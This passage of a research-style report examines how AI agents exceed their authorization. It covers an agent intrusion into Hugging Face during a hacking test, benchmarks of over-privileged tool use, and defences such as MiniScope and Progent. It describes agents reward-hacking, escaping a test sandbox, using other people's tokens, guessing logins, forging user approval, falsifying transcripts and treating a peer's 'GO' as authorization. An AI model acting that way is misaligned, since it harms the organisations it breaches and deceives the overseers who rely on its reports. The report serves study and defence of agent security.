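With the same flaws but narrower permissions, the agents would still have reached the workers and whatever data those workers handled. They would have had much more difficulty reaching other clusters, the private network and the code repositories. The refusal that the GPT-5.6 Sol agent met shows what this could have looked like. So although the agents got in through the flaws, the permissions explain most of how far they got. noze and trackr.live reach similar conclusions, but both rely on Hugging Face's timeline and so add no independent evidence.

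It would also be misleading to call the problem unpatched software. OpenAI describes the flaws that let agents out of the test environment as previously unknown, so there was no update to install. One flaw that agents exploited inside OpenAI on 19 July was already public, but it had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Although an organisation can't remove flaws nobody has found yet, it can check which of its service accounts have administrator rights. The objection also doesn't fit the first message board, which involved no flaw.

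Horatau's broader point, that these were familiar mistakes, is easier to accept. Willison (2026) quotes the lesson Hugging Face drew, that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". A human intruder could have found the same weaknesses, but agents can try many more combinations in the same time and replace a failed attempt almost immediately. *Every credential was a read*, an analysis by the security company Delinea, similarly emphasises how little effort it now takes to find the sequence that joins separate weaknesses.

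The daily figures fit this. Of the roughly 17,600 actions, noze counts 1,135 on 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July, the day the agents first got a command to run on a worker. Indirect routes like those in Gong and Qian's diagrams may have survived for years partly because no person had the patience to look for them. Hundreds of agents with a shared message board may well keep looking, even if most of what they try fails.

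### Three explanations of what the agents wanted

Hugging Face concluded in July that the agents were trying to cheat. By its account, the agents inferred that the company might have the test's solutions and broke in to steal them instead of solving the tasks.

OpenAI's later explanation also starts with cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns in the models' behaviour:

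- They looked for unintended ways to get a high score, which researchers call reward hacking.
- They kept working on tasks that appeared impossible.
- They communicated through channels OpenAI had not approved.
- They adopted goals from one another.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some earlier cheating, which may have encouraged the model to look for similar methods in the test.

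METR and Redwood Research give a somewhat different motive. They found that the attack grew out of the agents' joint effort to deceive the automated scorer, and that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag.

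OpenAI also reports this belief but says it was wrong. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, although the published version did. Many agents already had what they needed for a passing score, and the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

The assessment is probably the better source on the agents' motives, because the three researchers read the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Hugging Face inferred the motives from the agents' actions and some of their logs. If the agents had wanted only the answers, better protection for the solution files would have removed much of the reason for the attack. But agents looking for clues about a scorer might search anywhere, including a company's code and internal messages.

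The assessment has limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that in some drafting decisions it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future.

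### Did the agents know they lacked permission?

Some agents recognised the problem but continued. One agent reasoned that using a leaked token against Hugging Face was possibly outside the intended scope and "arguably unauthorized", then continued because of its goal. OpenAI published other examples in which agents refused. One agent saw others running commands on Hugging Face's workers, called it "clearly unethical", and declined to join.

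Another agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions covered only the test program. A second agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and went ahead. Nobody at OpenAI or with authority over Hugging Face's systems had approved this. In the terms of Ibrahim and Li's rules for agents, the instruction had no chain of delegation from a person. A system that checked for such a chain before each action could have blocked the agent regardless of what it believed.

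The intrusion was an escape, but the agents do not seem to have been trying to cause damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the cloud service, it requested a simulation instead of the real action.

It is harder to tell how far the case applies to agents in ordinary companies. These agents were taking a hacking test without the usual safeguards, and OpenAI's later measurements suggest that the safeguards would have made such behaviour much rarer. But the shared credential, the exposed tokens and the connector with administrator rights were ordinary mistakes unrelated to the test.

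### Other agents that exceeded their access

After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic looked for similar events in its own tests. According to Delinea, it disclosed that three Claude models had accessed the live systems of three organisations without permission during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. The models used methods as basic as exploiting weak passwords. These cases crossed a boundary between organisations, but a weak password is a failure of authentication, not authorization.

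OpenAI's agents also used outside websites before the July intrusion. Swarm traces describes an earlier report that they had shared answers to test questions through several public sites. In June, some agents tried to use a product made by Parse, a start-up whose staff later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. This again involved a boundary between systems. The test's rules did not permit the agents to share answers, but the operators of a public website that accepts posts from anyone have no reason to enforce another company's test rules.

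In one case from OpenAI's training runs, an agent exploited excessive permissions within a single environment, not a gap between connected systems. It had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had full administrator rights on the machine and used them to change the time. OpenAI's training process then rewarded the result. Removing the browser's extra rights would have been enough to prevent this, with no need to compare the rules of two systems.

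The cases are too few to show how often agents cross these gaps, and nearly all come from tests or training at AI companies. These companies keep detailed records of their agents' reasoning and had a strong reason to search those records after July. If an assistant at another company used a permission it was not supposed to have and nobody noticed, that company might have no such records and no reason to look.

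### Agents working for criminals

The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that a financially motivated attacker used a group of agents to compromise thousands of credentials. The agents worked autonomously, but they were doing what their operator wanted, so this was not an escape.

The right fix depends on whether an agent crosses a gap on its own or because its operator directed it to. An AI company can train its models to stop when they lack permission and monitor them for signs that they have not, but neither measure protects an organisation from agents whose operator has chosen to attack it. Replacing exposed tokens and removing unnecessary administrator rights would help in both cases, because a system can refuse an action that a valid credential does not cover, whatever the agent's reason for attempting it.

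## Do agents go beyond their permissions when tests make it possible?

The July 2026 intrusion is weak evidence of how often an agent doing office work would exceed its access. Researchers can estimate this better by giving many models the same tasks and tools and counting their choices. Most of these tests measure whether a model is inclined to use a powerful tool, since every model is able to. Most also test something milder than an escape, because the agent has permission to use every tool provided.

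### Choosing more power than the task needs

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario has one task and six tools, any of which can complete the task. Three are ordinary tools, and three have more power than the task needs. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to change an employee's manager in the company's records. An ordinary tool makes the change through the personnel system, which runs its usual checks and keeps a log. A high-privilege tool writes directly to the employee database and skips the checks.

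At first, the ordinary tools fail with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance. The agent has five turns, in which it can try again, switch to another ordinary tool, use a high-privilege tool or stop. Yang and colleagues count premature use, meaning that the agent uses a high-privilege tool before it has tried every ordinary one.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Errors made it much more likely. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Most models were more likely to choose tools that gave them administrator authority or skipped a safety check than tools that affected unnecessarily many people or systems.

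In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models in October 2026. They also recorded whether an agent used a high-privilege tool at any point and whether it finished the task. The table gives percentages of scenarios under the default instructions.

| Model | Premature use, Yang and colleagues | Premature use, Parkinson and colleagues | Any high-privilege use | Finished | Finished without a high-privilege tool |
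|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Not tested | 63.4 | 87.7 | 99.4 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9 | 56.6 | 70.4 | 76.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3 | 38.4 | 77.2 | 96.0 | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8 | 18.6 | 62.9 | 66.7 | 3.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0 | 18.0 | 87.3 | 92.8 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 82.0 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7 | 5.7 | 16.0 | 66.9 | 50.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 7.9 | 19.9 | 11.9 |

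The original measure makes some models look more restrained than they are, because it doesn't count high-privilege choices made after a model has tried all three ordinary tools. Kimi K2.5 usually tried all three first. It used a high-privilege tool prematurely in 18% of scenarios but eventually used one in 87%. Each ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt, so the high-privilege tools were never necessary.

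Low scores can also have different causes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to an error by calling a tool that did not exist, so its low score partly reflects a lack of ability. Its rate of premature use was less than a quarter of the figure Yang and colleagues had found. Parkinson and colleagues caution that the two studies used different settings and ran the models differently. The size of the gap suggests that these percentages depend on the setup and are not fixed traits of a model.

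Without the errors, the two smaller Qwen models used a high-privilege tool in only 8% and 6% of scenarios. The effect of the errors may matter for connected systems, where an agent that meets a stricter system than expected could look for another route instead of failing visibly, and could find one that is too permissive. The benchmark does not test this directly, because its errors are temporary faults, not refusals of permission.

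### What labels and instructions change

Parkinson and colleagues also tested whether agents choose better when they know how powerful each tool is. In one condition, they labelled every tool as read, write or administer and rated its privilege from 1 to 10. In another, they instructed the agent to use the least privilege necessary and to retry at the same level after a failure. A third condition combined the two. As a control, they labelled the tools with irrelevant response times.

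The privilege labels reduced premature use of high-privilege tools by up to 19 percentage points, while the response times did not reduce it for any model. But for four models, most of the reduction was only a delay, because the agents tried more of the ordinary tools and then used a high-privilege one anyway. The share of tasks they finished without a high-privilege tool changed by less than three percentage points.

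The combination worked better. Qwen3.5-397B finished 51% of tasks without a high-privilege tool, up from 19%, and Kimi K2.5 finished 31%, up from about 6%. Even so, five of the eight models finished less than a third of tasks this way in their best condition, in Claude's case mainly because it left so many tasks unfinished. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend using labels alongside enforced limits, not in place of them.

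Yang and colleagues found that general safety training did not reliably carry over to choosing tools with less privilege. Training aimed specifically at this choice substantially reduced unnecessary use of high-privilege tools.

### Written limits that agents overstep

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a permission boundary. The benchmark uses skills, which are documents that tell an agent how to do a kind of task and which actions it may take. In the first of two tests, ten models chose a skill for each of 600 requests. They failed in 35.5% to 52.7% of cases, mostly by choosing a broader skill than the request needed.

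In the second test, Li and colleagues gave each model a skill, a request and a full list of tools for email, online shopping or file management. Across 1,543 requests, the models chose tools beyond the smallest set that would have been enough in 43.8% to 61.2% of cases. They report failure rates as high as 92% when a broader option looked more convenient, and as high as 96% when models had to stay within a skill's stated limits.

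Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 56% of cases in this second test, although it had one of the best records on ToolPrivBench. Differences between the two benchmarks could explain this. In FORTIS, broader tools are easier to use because they need fewer details from the model. The scoring is also stricter, since any tool outside the reference set counts as over-privileged, even an unnecessary tool with little power. And the models only named the tools they would use. No software ran those tools, so no system could have blocked them. The results are therefore better evidence of how models plan than of how much access they would obtain.

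### Credentials that agents came across

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, gives two examples from staff use before release. In the first, an employee asked the model to propose a code change on GitHub, a service that hosts software projects, but the model was not logged in. It searched an internal system, found a GitHub token that it knew belonged to someone else, and used it instead of asking the employee to log in. The model escaped through a disagreement about who may hold a credential, as in the Okta and Drift breaches.

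In the other example, the model needed information from Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool for searching it. On the computer it was using, it found a token for Slack, the company's messaging service. It used the token to ask an automated assistant a question in a public channel, posting from the user's account. This case is less clear because the user had intentionally given the model broad permissions on that computer.

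Anthropic collected hundreds of observations from staff and used another model to review about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions in Claude Code. Anthropic found occasional further cases of Opus 4.6 aggressively acquiring tokens, but did not report a rate. In a separate test, Anthropic made computer tasks impossible to complete as intended and left an obvious shortcut, such as credentials that would get past a login screen. Opus 4.6 took these shortcuts slightly less often than its predecessor, but it used other unapproved workarounds more often and kept using them even when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) discouraged them.

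A later test gave agents a login screen but no credentials. Every production Claude model in the test tried to guess the login in 100% of runs, according to Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious hacks of the test environment in about 20% of runs. The test does not involve an authorization gap, but it shows that the models treated the login screen as an obstacle to the task rather than a sign that they lacked access. They may have assumed that whoever set the task wanted them to get in.

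Anthropic had accidentally encouraged this. Some training tasks opened on a login screen without supplying credentials, and models were rewarded for getting past it. An audit found that about half of the computer-use training environments rewarded hacking or left an opening for it. Anthropic had checked them with older models that could not find some of the openings. It withdrew the affected environments from future training until it could improve them.

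The rate was much lower in Anthropic's monitoring of internal use, which found Fable 5.1 circumventing restrictions to reach a user's goal in less than 0.01% of completions. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. In another, a helper agent refused to post a code review, saying that a message from another agent was not consent from the user. Fable 5.1 then started a second helper and told it that the instructions came from the user personally, although the user had only said "post". A permission check blocked this command.

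The figures of 100% and 0.01% are compatible. The login test contains only tasks that the agent cannot complete with the access it has, while ordinary work may rarely require access the agent lacks. The figures also count different things. A completion is usually a single response from the model, and a long task can require hundreds. If a task took 200 completions and each had an independent 0.01% chance of a violation, about 2% of such tasks would include at least one violation.

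Monitoring can also miss cases. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests, but it overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth.

An outside partner found a case that closely fits the definition of an authorization gap. It ran Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, a closed test environment, but let the model send code to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to retrieve files it was not supposed to reach. As in Hardy's example from Tymshare, a compiler used its own access on behalf of a party that lacked it. The partner considered the case borderline and fixed the flaw. Anthropic rated the case low in severity, partly because the model did not hide what it had done or alter anything outside the test.

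Anthropic also runs a broad automated test of its models' behaviour. A commentary on the card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, repeats Anthropic's list of what the test doesn't cover, which includes impossible tasks, very long tasks and groups of agents. The July intrusion involved all three. The card's rates also may not apply to Anthropic's current models, because the company announced a newer version on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

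### How much do a product's safeguards help?

After the July intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task while it takes ExploitGym. It compared the short, generic system prompts it uses for research models with the system prompt and harness of Codex, its coding agent. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. In preliminary experiments with the Codex setup, the tendency to compromise outside systems "can drop" to less than 1% of its level under the research prompts. Elsewhere in the same report, OpenAI describes a more than hundredfold drop with ChatGPT's harness and prompt, and it is unclear whether these are separate results.

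This is a large reduction, but it is relative, and OpenAI does not give the starting rate with the result. If 400 of 1,000 runs had compromised outside systems under the research prompts, fewer than four would do so with the product's safeguards, but the real number could be much higher or lower. The risk of a breach may also fall less than the number of misbehaving agents does, because one agent can share a credential it finds with all the others, as happened in July.

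The result may not hold elsewhere. OpenAI reports it without naming the model or giving the number of runs, and "can drop" does not specify how often the fall is that large. The test uses the same hacking exercise that led to the intrusion, but an agent that processes invoices will meet different obstacles. The prompt and the harness also changed together, so a company that puts the same model in its own harness cannot tell how much of the benefit it would keep.

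Other tests suggest that the effect of instructions varies widely. In the ToolPrivBench rerun, the instruction to use the least privilege reduced GPT-5.2's use of high-privilege tools from 16% of scenarios to about 5%. With the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B still used them in more than half of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B used them slightly more often than without it. Anthropic also found with Opus 4.6 that a system prompt can fail to stop unapproved workarounds.

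A prompt that restrains one model may also work less well after further training. In one of the training runs behind its research model, OpenAI found that models probed systems outside their tasks more often as training progressed. OpenAI would therefore need to repeat the test for each new model.

### How much access do deployed agents have?

In these tests, the researchers choose the agent's tools. There is much less evidence about the tools and permissions that organisations actually give their agents. Surapani and colleagues cite a study of public Model Context Protocol repositories that counted 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which were designed to take actions. They also cite research showing that the servers that provide such tools often run with broad access to the computers that host them.

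The count shows how quickly developers are building tools, but not how many are in use or which credentials they carry. Zhou and Zhang distinguish what an agent can call from what it is authorized to do. A tool for deleting records is harmless if its token permits only reading, and a simple search tool can be dangerous if its account can read every file. A more useful study would count how many tool servers in use check the requester's authority before each action. Surapani and colleagues cite two works for these figures but don't report that number from either.

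Companies that sell security products also survey organisations about their agents' access. These surveys are weak evidence, because the seller benefits from alarming answers and the people who reply may be those who already have a problem. Respondents also usually report what they believe about their systems, which can differ from the actual permissions. Surapani and colleagues excluded vendor marketing from their review and used industry reports only for statistics that had no peer-reviewed source, labelling them as such.

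Even a perfect record of agents' behaviour would not capture all of the risk. Zhou and Zhang argue that evaluations should examine both what agents did and which unauthorized actions the system would still have allowed. If an assistant completes 10,000 tasks without opening salary files that its service account can read, the authorization gap still exists, even though the assistant has misused nothing.

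The difference matters when a company changes models. Suppose it replaces Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Kimi K2.5 and leaves the permissions unchanged. In the ToolPrivBench rerun, Sonnet used a high-privilege tool in 8% of scenarios and Kimi in 87%. With no new access, the agent would be far more likely to use the excess access it already had. Parkinson and colleagues mention a benchmark called Ajar that measures how much privilege a defence leaves open, which comes closer to measuring that excess than a count of misuse does.

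### Tests that stay inside one trust domain

None of these tests clearly spans several trust domains. ToolPrivBench simulates its tools, so no outside service has to accept or reject a credential. FORTIS keeps email, shopping and files separate, and Anthropic's login test runs inside individual test environments. OpenAI does not say whether the systems in its new test belong to more than one simulated organisation. The GitHub token did cross from one company's systems to another's, but that was a single incident, not a controlled test.

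The results therefore apply mainly to agents that choose tools that look more powerful than the task requires. Gaps between organisations can be harder to see. An agent could score perfectly on ToolPrivBench and still follow a route like the one that turned a clerk into a manager, because it would never have to choose such a tool.

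## Can an agent be given only the access its task needs?

An agent cannot use a permission it does not have, even if it tends to choose powerful tools. But companies usually grant an agent's credentials when they set it up. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* observes that the agent then holds every tool its role might need, whatever the current task. The alternative is to grant access for one task and withdraw it afterwards. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* points out that companies often review employees' permissions once a quarter, which is far too slow for agents that may exist for only a few minutes.

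### Five changes to the assistant's credentials

The assistant in the running example works for every employee through one service account, and its ticketing token has the scope "manage tickets". The company could narrow this access in five ways.

A company could start by giving the assistant its own identity and including the employee's identity in each request. The file server's records would then show which program read a log and for whom. This identifies the principal but does not define what a role such as "operator" permits. Identity providers have begun to sell products for this. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) says Okta's Cross App Access extends OAuth with cryptographically protected links between a user, an agent and an application. This gives the company's identity provider more control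 over those connections, but the scheme does not compare the agent's request with what the user asked for. The IETF draft proposal *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026) would go further by tying each token to a task and a declared purpose.

The company could also request a separate token for each service. If the ticketing token names the ticketing service as its audience, the cloud account has to refuse it. The supplier still receives the token with every request, but can no longer use it anywhere else. This only partly resolves who may hold the credential, because the assistant could still hand the token to the cloud job.

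Rich authorization requests, another OAuth extension, replace a scope name with a structured list of operations. The assistant could request permission to create tickets in the sales-reporting project, without attachments, instead of permission to "manage tickets". The two companies would then have to agree on what each field in the list means, rather than on what "manage tickets" means, and the supplier's software would have to enforce the list. The list can also remain in force after the reason for it has gone. IETF's *OAuth Mission* (2026), also a draft, notes that such an entry states what is permitted but does not specify the task it serves or its own life cycle.

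Tokens that expire within a few minutes reduce mismatches between systems over whether a permission is still valid, though an agent can make many calls in that time. A short lifetime also doesn't control who holds the token before it expires.

The last change deals with copied tokens by tying each token to a cryptographic key that stays with the assistant. Under DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the assistant uses its private key to sign a short statement of each request's address, method and time. The token contains a fingerprint of the matching public key, so the ticketing service can check that the sender has the private key. Mutual TLS achieves much the same with a certificate that the assistant presents when it opens the encrypted connection. An intruder who found the token in a support file, as happened at Okta, would fail the check, and so would a cloud job that had only the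 token.

Binding helps less when an agent controls the computer that stores the key. The agents that took control of Hugging Face's computers could probably have used any key stored on them. Binding also doesn't limit the assistant, because it is the key's rightful holder. Even with all five changes, the assistant could still paste customer names from the log into a ticket it has permission to create.

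Some tasks need a permission that nobody can specify in advance. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of asking an agent to transfer a quarter of one bank balance to another bank. No fixed scope can express the right amount, because it depends on a balance the agent has not read yet. The paper proposes that services treat the task as the authorization, allow only the operations it implies, and keep no permission in place after it ends.

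### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, so its rules affect how many of these changes companies will adopt. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the access rules for the revision of 28 July 2026.

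The protocol makes authorization optional. If a tool server supports authorization and agents reach it over the web, it should follow the protocol's authorization rules. A server that runs on the user's computer and exchanges data directly with the agent's software should instead get its credentials from its environment.

Where the rules apply, audience restriction is compulsory. The agent's software must name the server it wants a token for, as Model Context Protocol (2025) already required, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other recipient. This works only if the system that issues the tokens supports it. Zuplo, which sells software for managing such connections, says in its help page *token audience validation failed* that most issuers do not name the tool server as the audience by default. It advises customers to change the issuer's settings or, if that fails, to make each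 server expect the identifier the issuer uses. If a company set two servers to expect the same identifier, each would accept the other's tokens.

The protocol also forbids a tool server from passing the agent's token on to another service. If the assistant reaches the ticketing supplier through a tool server, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires that server to use a separate token from the supplier's own issuer. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for this rule. A forwarded token can bypass limits that depend on its audience, and it makes the supplier's records misleading about the source of a request. If several services accept the same token, an intruder who compromises one of them can use it at the others.

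The ban removes one kind of replay but puts the tool server in the same position as Hardy's compiler. The server now has its own authority at the supplier and must use it only for actions the current user is allowed to take. The protocol addresses one version of this problem by requiring a tool server that uses a single fixed identity at an outside service to get the user's consent for each new program that connects through it.

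An assistant is meant to start with few scopes. If a request needs a scope the assistant lacks, the server can refuse it and list the scopes required. The assistant's software then asks for a new token with those scopes added to the ones it had requested before. Keeping the old scopes avoids repeated interruptions, but this procedure never removes any. An assistant that works through ten tasks in one session could end up with a token that covers all ten.

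The core rules use bearer tokens and recommend short lifetimes, but they do not require binding tokens to a key. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, their July revision requires the agent's software to check the issuer whenever an authorization response includes one, and reinforces the rule that a program's credentials belong only to the authorization server that issued them. These checks would not have prevented Microsoft's two failures to check a token's issuer, which happened in systems receiving tokens.

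### MiniScope: the smallest permissions for a plan

A protocol can carry narrow permissions, but somebody still has to choose them. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses them automatically and keeps the real credentials away from the agent.

1. The agent submits a plan that lists the calls it intends to make.
2. MiniScope finds the least costly set of scopes that covers those calls.
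3. The user approves or refuses any scopes the agent does not already have.
4. The agent receives a session token that works only through MiniScope.
5. MiniScope checks each call against the approved scopes, attaches the user's real credential and forwards the call.

MiniScope compares scopes using the services' public documentation of which operations each scope permits. A scope is broader than another if it permits everything the other does and more. Scope names do not reliably indicate which is broader. In Microsoft's Outlook, for example, the scope for reading and writing mail does not include everything in the scope for reading it.

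Many operations work with more than one scope, including 24 of the 37 in Google Calendar, so choosing the narrowest scope for each call does not always give the best combination. Zhu and colleagues instead look for the set of scopes that covers every call and minimises Σ cost(s) · x(s), where x(s) is 1 if the set includes scope s and 0 if not, and cost(s) depends on how many operations s permits. Suppose one call needs either scope A, which permits 4 operations, or scope C, which permits 7, and another call needs either scope B, which permits 5, or scope C. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call gives a total of 4 + 5 = 9, while choosing C for both gives 7.

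There may be no single smallest set of permissions for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) observes that MiniScope uses a cost model to choose among the remaining options and does not discuss whether the best solution is unique. Suppose one scope permits seven operations, including deleting files, and another permits eight harmless ones. Simply counting operations would favour the first. Zhu and colleagues allow for other cost models, but someone would have to decide how much worse deletion is than reading.

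The researchers applied the solver to the nine connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered in 2025. Six requested more access than their advertised functions needed.

| Connector | Operations permitted, ChatGPT | Operations under MiniScope's choice | Operations permitted, Claude | Operations under MiniScope's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
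| Google file storage | 27 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Notion | 32 | 13 | 32 | 29 |
| Dropbox | 44 | 25 | Not tested | Not tested |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors were presented as read-only, but their permissions also allowed changes and deletions. This is some of the best published evidence of excess access in products people use, although it covers only a few connectors and the companies may have changed them since.

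The other tests used requests that a language model had written for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. Zhu and colleagues asked five models to choose the scopes. The three commercial models agreed with MiniScope in 70% to 83% of cases, and the two open models in 20% to 34%. The comparison treated MiniScope's answers as correct, so the figures measure how well models solve its optimisation problem, not whether the solutions suit users. For tasks across several applications, the average time rose from 4.9 seconds to 5.2 with MiniScope and to 20.5 when GPT-5 chose the scopes.

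MiniScope needs a plan, but an agent often cannot write a complete one at the start. If the plan changes, the solver runs again, keeps the scopes the user has already approved and requests the smallest addition. In one example from the paper, a user asks the agent to answer an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The new plan needs full access to the mailbox instead of permission to read it, so the user sees an unexpected request. But the user sees no request if the new plan stays within the approved scopes, so an agent with permission to send Slack messages could send one to anyone in the company.

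*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) takes a different approach to unknown plans with CapScope, a system for coding agents. Before the agent sees any project files or tool output, a model predicts the most authority the whole task could need. This prediction sets a ceiling that text the agent reads later cannot raise. The protection depends on the prediction's accuracy, since a ceiling that is too low blocks legitimate work and one that is too high leaves the agent with access it doesn't need.

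### Letting the token's issuer judge the task

El Helou and colleagues move the decision about access to the authorization server, which normally receives the scopes an agent requests but not the reason for them. In their design, a trusted intermediary records the user's request and sends it to the server, where a language model checks whether each tool the agent asks for fits the task. The server then issues a token for only the tools that fit.

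The researchers tested this with GPT-4o on tasks for 12 real tool servers, mixing requests for suitable tools with requests for unsuitable ones. Most of the unsuitable tools came from the same server as the right one, which made them harder to reject. They repeated the test on Toucan, a public collection of tasks.

| Tools the task needs | Correct decisions, own tasks | Needed tools approved, own tasks | Correct decisions, Toucan | Needed tools approved, Toucan |
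|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 86% | 82% | 82% | 88% |
| 3 | 72% | 57% | 82% | 86% |

The errors compound because an agent generally needs all its tools to finish a task. If each of three tools has an independent 57% chance of approval, the agent gets all three only about 19% of the time. When El Helou and colleagues combined the decisions for each task, the false negative rate reached 0.78 on their own three-tool tasks. Judging by the figures for individual tools, the model also approved about one in eight unsuitable requests on those tasks.

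Toucan's tasks often list the required actions, whereas the researchers' own tasks leave the model to infer them. The design may therefore suit routine jobs with explicit instructions better than a request to find out why a report failed. Models newer than GPT-4o would probably do better, but a wrong refusal may do more than delay the task if, like the errors in ToolPrivBench, it leads the agent to try a more powerful tool.

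### Progent: checking every call

Tokens usually permit a kind of operation, not a particular use of it. The software around the agent could check each use, but *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that common agent frameworks control which tools an agent can see and do not authorize each call by default. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) adds such a check.

A Progent policy is a set of rules that allow or forbid tool calls based on the tool and the details of the call. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more, but ordinary software enforces the rules.

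Untrusted text could do damage by influencing these changes. Progent applies a change automatically only if the new policy allows no calls that the old one did not, and any other change needs somebody's approval. To compare the policies, it uses an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether logical conditions are compatible. The agent can therefore start with a narrow policy and an incomplete plan, and no text it reads can widen the policy without that approval.

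Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that places an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads. With no defence, 39.9% of attacks succeeded. The first policy, with no later changes, reduced this to 2.5%. With changes allowed, the rate fell to 1.0%, and to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. The agents' success at their real tasks stayed about the same.

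The 1.0% and 3.9% results came from a setting that approved every expansion automatically, so they were due to the policies the language model wrote, not the solver's guarantee. This is encouraging about the models, but the guarantee still depends on whoever approves the changes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) had criticised an earlier version of Progent because handwritten policies are prone to error and malicious text might cause an update to relax them. The solver answers the second criticism if the approver refuses such updates.

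These tests measure resistance to an attacker's instructions. They don't show how Progent would perform against an agent that looks for access on its own, as OpenAI's agents did. A fixed rule should stop such an agent equally well, but only if the agent's tool calls pass through Progent's check. When Progent runs as a separate intermediary, it cannot control tools built into the agent's software. An agent with a built-in command line and a token it had found, like Claude Opus 4.6 with its colleague's GitHub token, could bypass Progent.

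### Harmless permissions that add up

MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions for each service separately, so it would not stop the assistant from copying customer names from the log into a ticket sent to the supplier. Progent can restrict who receives a message, but in Shi and colleagues' example, the rule for the permitted recipient allows any text.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) adds forbidden combinations of actions to the permission itself. It defines a scope as S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the permitted resources, A the types of action, D the classes of data and X the combinations of actions the agent must not perform. The company could put the combination of "read customer data" and "send text outside the company" in X. According to Zhou and Zhang, the system records the agent's actions in a session and rejects any action that would complete a forbidden combination.

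The categories have to be fine enough. If the company defined the first action only as "read a file", the rule would block the assistant's job, which requires reading a log and then writing to the supplier. If the rule covered only customer data, somebody would have to label the log correctly. Zhou and Zhang add that the system's guarantee assumes adequate restrictions and a server that decides on one action at a time. If the server decided on several at once, two actions that are harmless alone could both pass before the record showed either.

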